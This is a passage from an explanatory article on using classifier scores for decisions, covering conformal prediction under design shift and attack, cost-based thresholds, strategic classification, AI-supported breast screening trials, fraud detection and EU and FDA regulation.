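3. Calculate how likely the design program, guided by that model, would have been to choose the protein left out. Divide by how likely that protein was under the original sampling. The result is its weight.
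4. After doing this for every protein, keep y if the designed protein's error is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of all the errors.

The weights differ from ordinary importance weights because each one uses the design distribution that would have arisen from a slightly different dataset. With 96 measured proteins and 111 possible values of y, computing the weights directly would require training 10,767 models. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, Fannjiang and colleagues found a shortcut that requires only 97.

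With plenty of data, a simpler option is to set aside calibration cases that neither the model nor the design program has used. Once the model is fixed, ordinary weighted conformal prediction is valid.

### Coverage for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, covering every combination of two variants at 13 positions, which other researchers had already measured. They trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 of these proteins, then chose designed proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0 every protein is equally likely, and a higher λ selects more strongly for predicted brightness. They ran 2,000 trials for each setting, with simulated measurement noise.

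Coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ rose and narrowed with more training data. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals were valid but uninformative to the engineer, because they contained the entire range of brightness in the dataset.

The proteins' brightness was measured at a blue and a red wavelength, and how far it made sense to optimise differed between the two. For red brightness, the chance that the whole interval lay above the brightness of one of the original proteins began to fall beyond λ = 2, while for blue it was still rising at λ = 6. The predicted red brightness kept rising with λ, so an engineer who looked only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop.

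A larger experiment used more than 8.5 million sequences for the protein shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. A neural network predicted how well each would package its genetic cargo. With 10,000 separate calibration sequences, Fannjiang and colleagues again got coverage very close to 90%. Almost no sets were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. An infinite set always contains the truth, so if 17% are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, the finite sets contain the truth only about 88% of the time.

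The method requires the probability that the design program would choose each input, which an engineer can usually calculate or simulate for their own program. The program must also choose with some randomness. If it always returned the protein with the highest prediction, almost all the weight would usually fall on that protein, and its prediction set would contain every value. An attacker's choices have no known distribution, so the method offers no protection against them.

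### Many rounds of design

Design often continues for several rounds, with the model retrained on each new batch of results. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the guarantee to this case. They start from a more general question: given n + 1 cases without their order, how likely is it that case i came last? If f is the joint density of the sequence, the answer is

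weight of case i = (sum of f over all orders with case i last) / (sum of f over all orders)

Prinster and colleagues prove that with these weights, coverage holds for any joint distribution that has a density. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density, so each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

The general version is unusable in practice, because 20 calibration cases and one new case can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, and the engineer would have to know f. In repeated design, the relationship between input and label stays fixed and the program's selection rule is known, so most of the formula cancels. Prinster and colleagues derived usable algorithms for this case. They report that the algorithms maintained coverage in simulated protein design and in tasks where a model chose which examples to label next, while the leading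 earlier methods did not.

### Rewarding a program for confident predictions

A design program can also use conformal prediction as part of its reward. *Confidence is the key* (van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues, 2026) did this for cyclic peptides, ring-shaped chains of amino acids that could become drugs if they can pass through cell membranes. A classifier scored how likely each peptide was to be permeable, and reinforcement learning trained a generator to raise that score. The run started from about 150 known peptides, and the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.87 over 350 steps.

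Calibrating the permeable and non-permeable classes separately gave each peptide two values, P₁ and P₀, which measure how well it fits with known permeable and non-permeable peptides respectively. A P₀ of 0.2 means that about a fifth of the known non-permeable peptides fit their class no better than this peptide does. A prediction of permeability counted as confident if P₁ was above 0.2 and P₀ was below 0.2. While the score rose steeply, the average P₁ rose only from 0.15 to 0.23 and the average P₀ fell from 0.35 to 0.23. Many high-scoring peptides therefore still resembled non-permeable ones too closely for a confident prediction.

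Half of the valid peptides met the standard after 150 steps with the best version of the reward that directly favoured confident predictions. Van Weesep and colleagues conclude that this version produced more confident hits than the raw score did, but they report no significant difference in the number in the caption to their comparison.

The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to either group of hits. As the paper acknowledges, it assumes that new peptides come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The generator changes the distribution of new peptides, and no reweighting corrects for this. Once P₁ and P₀ are part of the reward, counting hits by those same values cannot show whether the peptides are permeable.

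### Prediction sets under bounded attack

Smoothing can extend a conformal guarantee to inputs that an attacker has altered slightly. The engineer averages each label's strangeness over noisy copies of the input, for the calibration cases as well as for new ones. By the limit on smoothed scores, an attack of length r can raise Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed strangeness by at most r/σ. The engineer therefore replaces the cutoff q with

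q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ)

If the correct label is in the set for the unaltered input at cutoff q, it is also in the set for every altered version at cutoff q′. Average coverage is still at least 1 − α, apart from a small allowance for estimating the averages from a finite number of copies.

The sets grow quickly with the size of the attack. With q = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, the cutoff rises to 0.85 for r = 0.25, to 0.94 for r = 0.5 and to 0.994 for r = 1. At r = 1, the set leaves out "healthy" only if its smoothed score is below 0.006. The guarantee also requires the unaltered inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. An attacker who can choose which scans to submit, as well as alter them, can violate this assumption by submitting only scans for which the set is wrong.

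## When a score can carry a high-stakes decision

How sure someone has to be before acting on a classifier's score depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A guarantee can limit how often the classifier is wrong, but it doesn't determine how sure they have to be.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an input has the property, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average, and not acting costs p · C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

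p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The decision threshold is 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.99 if the reverse is true. The accuracy of very high scores therefore matters most where a false alarm is the worse mistake, as when a surgeon removes an organ or a bank accuses a customer of fraud. In screening for a deadly disease, the difficult cases score close to 0.01, so it makes little difference whether a score of 0.99 should have been 0.90.

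*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines the cost threshold with the correction for prevalence. For the classifier that was calibrated on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then used where 1% are sick, the correction divides the odds by 99. An original score of 0.5 therefore becomes a corrected probability of 0.01. A clinic that applied the threshold of 0.01 to the original scores would act on risks as low as 1 in 9,800.

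### What a calibration error costs

A calibration error does harm only when it changes the decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the exact loss. If inputs with a certain score have the property with frequency c, and the cost threshold is t, a wrong decision about them loses

(C_FP + C_FN) · |c − t|

per input on average. Suppose a false alarm costs 99 and a miss costs 1, so t is 0.99. A classifier scores some inputs 0.995, but only 90% of them have the property. Acting on them loses 100 × 0.09 = 9 per input, nine times the cost of a miss. With the two costs swapped, t is 0.01, acting is right at either frequency, and the same calibration error costs nothing.

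Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that no rule based on the score alone can do better than recalibrating it and applying the cost threshold. If the true frequency never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold instead works equally well. Both methods need the same labelled data.

Neither repair helps when inputs with the same score have different risks. In the earlier example, a classifier scored every scan 0.5, although 20% of frontal and 80% of lateral scans showed the disease. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, making the same decision for every scan is wrong 50% of the time, while acting only on lateral scans is wrong 20% of the time. With a threshold of 0.01, however, the doctor should act on both kinds of scan, so the difference in risk doesn't change the decision.

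Acting on a classifier's flags is better than never acting only if the share of flagged cases that are true exceeds a threshold set by how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case. Epic's first sepsis score, which was right in about one alert in eight at Michigan, would meet this condition only if a missed case were at least seven times as bad as a false alarm. According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), miscalibration matters most at low thresholds and when many patients are selected.

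### When to refer a case

A classifier can also abstain and pass the case to a person or a better test. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. If a referral costs C_R and always leads to the right answer, it is the cheapest option when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.2 for a referral, the classifier should refer every case with a probability between 0.002 and 0.80. If the referral loss, C_R, were above 0.99, referring a case would never reduce the expected loss. In practice, C_R has to include delays and the reviewer's mistakes, which may be frequent because the referred cases are the hard ones.

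Selective classification starts from a target error rate instead of costs. The classifier decides only the cases where it is most confident, and an engineer adjusts the cutoffs until the error rate among those cases meets the target. In the invented table of 100 scans near the start, a threshold of 0.5 gives 24 errors. If a specialist takes the 30 scans that score between 0.5 and 0.9, the classifier makes 9 errors on the remaining 70, so its error rate falls from 24% to 13%.

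Abstention only catches errors that come with middling scores. An input that is far from the training data, or that someone has optimised against the classifier, can score 0.999 and not trigger abstention.

### Conditions that users can check

Anyone who uses a threshold or referral rule assumes that scores still mean what they meant when they were last measured. Users can check several things to judge whether this is likely.

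The most basic requirement is a supply of recent labels from the setting where people use the classifier. Without them, a hospital that acts on scores above 0.01 could not tell that its scores had become too low, and would keep ignoring patients who scored just below the threshold but whose real risk was well above 0.01.

Acting on a score can make the true label unobservable. A bank that refuses every applicant below a threshold never learns which of them would have repaid. It can collect some of these labels by lending to a small random share of them, but it has to bear the losses on those loans.

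Users also need to know how much optimisation pressure the inputs have been under. A chemist can record how many compounds a program scored for each one it selected, and a developer can set a divergence budget. Without such a figure, users can't put a useful limit on the risk for selected inputs from an error rate measured on ordinary ones. They can't meet this condition if outsiders have a copy of the classifier, because nobody can count the outsiders' attempts.

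A second check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the classifier's. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of true cases, a human reviewer misses 10%, and a flag from either one is enough to catch a case. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.5%. If the reviewer misses 60% of the cases that the classifier misses, together they miss 3%. A hospital can measure this overlap by mixing cases the classifier is known to have missed into the reviewer's ordinary work, without showing the reviewer the scores.

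A mistake that someone can notice and undo does less damage, so the decision can be made at a lower probability. If closing a customer's account by mistake costs a bank 99 times as much as missing a fraud, the bank needs a fraud probability of at least 0.99 before closing it. If the bank only delays a payment for a day, and a wrongful delay costs the same as a missed fraud, 0.5 is enough. The bank can also check calibration near 0.5 with far fewer labels than near 0.99. But an error that nobody notices can't be reversed, so the bank also has to measure what share of its mistakes customers report, and how quickly.

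### People who change their features

When a score decides who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, applicants have a reason to change whatever the classifier measures. Researchers call this strategic classification. In the standard model, the decision-maker chooses a classifier, and each applicant can change their features at a cost. An applicant does so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

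The cost of changing inputs limits how far anyone will push a score. Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 to an applicant and the classifier is linear. One feature raises the logit by 0.3 per unit and costs 200 per unit to change, so an applicant who spends no more than the loan is worth can raise the logit by at most 1.5. Another feature raises the logit by only 0.1 per unit but costs 20 per unit, so the same spending can raise it by 5, enough to move a score from 0.5 to 0.993. The feature with the smaller weight is more dangerous because it is cheaper to fake. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a general version of this limit and build it into training.

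If the lender knows exactly what it costs applicants to change a feature, gaming need not reduce accuracy. When every applicant can raise their logit by 1.5, the lender can raise the cutoff by 1.5 and accept the same people, although honest applicants just above the original cutoff must then game the score too and bear the cost. But if the feature costs half as much to change as the lender believed, applicants can gain 3.0, and everyone up to 1.5 below the original cutoff can get in. If it costs twice as much, they can gain only 0.75, and the lender turns away good applicants.

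Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that whenever the assumed cost function differs from the real one, there is a population on which a perfect classifier exists for each, yet any classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs may do no better than guessing under the real ones. That population is a worst case, built to exploit the mistake. But they also found that for two normally distributed groups with many features, even a slight error in the costs could bring accuracy close to guessing. Errors about the features that are easiest to change did the most damage.

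One remedy is to list every cost function that seems plausible and train the classifier with the best worst-case performance across them. The guarantee holds only if the real cost function is on the list. Other researchers learn the costs by releasing a classifier, watching how people respond and adjusting it, but this doesn't help where even one bad round would be unacceptable.

The model's assumption that changing a feature never changes the true property is often false. An applicant who borrows money from a friend to inflate a bank balance is no more likely to repay a loan, but one who pays off an old debt may be, and a lender should welcome that change. Raising the score by changing a feature is an improvement if the feature helps to cause repayment, and gaming if the feature is only correlated with repayment.

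A lender can use later repayments to check whether a rise in scores is real. Suppose that before applicants knew how the score worked, 80% of borrowers who scored 0.8 repaid. If many more people now score 0.8 and 80% of them still repay, most of the rise is probably real. If only 60% do, many of them have probably gamed the score, unless something else, such as a recession, has lowered repayment.

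### Breast screening in Sweden

Most women who attend breast screening don't have cancer, and they gain nothing by changing how their scans look to a classifier. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised trial that compared this with using a classifier's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

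*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44.2% reduction that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives for the whole trial.

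The table shows the results. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors then diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With the classifier | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
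| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common. The rate with the classifier was 0.88 times the ordinary rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so the new system passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The higher detection rate is therefore good evidence that the system finds more cancers but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

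Several of the conditions held. The trial produced labels in the programme that would use the classifier, although waiting for interval cancers took two years. Nobody was optimising the scans against the classifier. Mistakes in the score did limited damage because a cancer with a low score still went to a radiologist. Further tests could clear a woman called back by mistake, but a missed cancer kept growing until someone found it.

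The human check was only partly independent because the radiologists could see the software's marks, and a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at an area it left unmarked. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) is about this kind of problem in breast imaging. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided it by hiding the classifier's results from the radiologists until they had made their own assessments.

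Cancer detection was also higher with AI in routine breast screening in Germany and Denmark. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while a similar share of women were called back. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

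### When the other side fights back

People profit from the mistakes of detectors for malware, payment fraud and deepfakes. Malware writers can often run a commercial detector on their own computers and keep changing a program until it passes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of ordinary malware, and each altered version has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one version passes is 63% after 100 versions and 99.3% after 500. If each version costs a cent to make and test, the detector adds about a dollar to the cost of an attack, on average. An attacker who used the detector's scores to guide the changes would need fewer attempts.

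Such opponents usually want a low score, so they reduce the reliability of high and low scores by different amounts. In an invented example, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. After the fraudsters adapt, it flags only 30% of the fraudulent payments.

| | Before they adapt | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged payments that are fraudulent | 8.3% | 2.9% |
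| Unflagged payments that are fraudulent | 0.010% | 0.071% |

A flag is still useful evidence afterwards, because a flagged payment is about 29 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one. The absence of a flag now means very little, because it cuts the risk only to seven tenths of the average, compared with a tenth before. Deepfake detectors have the same weakness, so a high "fake" score can justify a closer look at a video even when a low score is no reason to think the video is real.

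Fresh labels help less in fraud detection than in a hospital, because fraudsters respond to each update. Banks also lose labels when they block payments, since they may never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Making each attempt harder is a more lasting defence. A bank can limit how many payments a new account may try, delay its response so that a fraudster learns less from each refusal, and rely on features that take years to fake, such as a long account history.

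### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many classifiers used in medicine, hiring and lending. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. A system that keeps learning after its release must limit feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs influence its later inputs. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

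Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't mention calibration. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities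 must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its most detailed advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

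The draft comes closer than Article 15 to the conditions above. The FDA asks manufacturers to report performance with confidence intervals, broken down by type of patient, clinical site and equipment. It also asks them to give results for each threshold that users can choose, and to explain how they set the thresholds and calibrated the output. The test data should be independent of the training data, for example from entirely different clinical sites. If a doctor makes the final decision, the FDA may want a test of the doctor and the device together.

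The draft also warns that performance can degrade after release. In a passage quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, it says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance. The FDA's separate *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is already final, describes how a manufacturer can get certain future changes to a device approved in advance. This makes it easier to retrain a classifier when its performance drops.

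In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper rates a device on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which speaks for manufacturers among others, supports this approach but wants it refined.

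### Whether a classifier should decide alone

People who favour letting classifiers decide alone can point to ScreenTrustCAD. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the classifier by itself found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists are scarce, and a human check may add little if the radiologist mostly follows the score. Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for a human check, as when a bank has to approve a card payment within seconds.

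But the classifier in ScreenTrustCAD could act alone only to clear a scan. The scans it flagged went to a meeting of radiologists, who decided which women to call back.

An earlier study by Dembrower and colleagues, described in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, looked at that decision. They applied a classifier to old scans and found that it could have cleared many women without a radiologist and without missing any cancer that radiologists had detected. The study included 547 women with cancer. Even if radiologists had detected every case, finding no misses would only show that the miss rate was below about 0.5%.

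The main argument against letting a classifier decide alone is that a country may use the same one for every scan. A fault in the software would then affect every clinic at once, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only one. A radiologist would also probably notice if a new scanner produced strange images, but a classifier can keep giving them ordinary scores.

Under the referral rule, part of this dispute becomes a calculation. Suppose the lowest-scoring scans contain one cancer in 5,000, and a radiologist would find half of those cancers. A programme then pays for 10,000 readings for each cancer found, or $100,000 at $10 a reading. If the real rate is one in 1,000, the cost is $20,000. People can disagree about how much to spend, but they first need to know the real rate. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in 5,000 takes 15,000 low-scoring scans that all remain cancer-free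 after two years.

A programme that lets its classifier clear scans could keep checking it by sending a random 2% of the cleared scans to radiologists. With 100,000 cleared scans a year, that is 2,000 readings. Finding no cancer in them would only show that the cancer rate among cleared scans was below about one in 670, so the audit could miss a gradual decline in the classifier's accuracy. But it would detect a collapse. If the scores stopped carrying any information, the cleared scans would contain cancer at the ordinary rate of about 8 per 1,000, and the audit sample would include about 16 cases.
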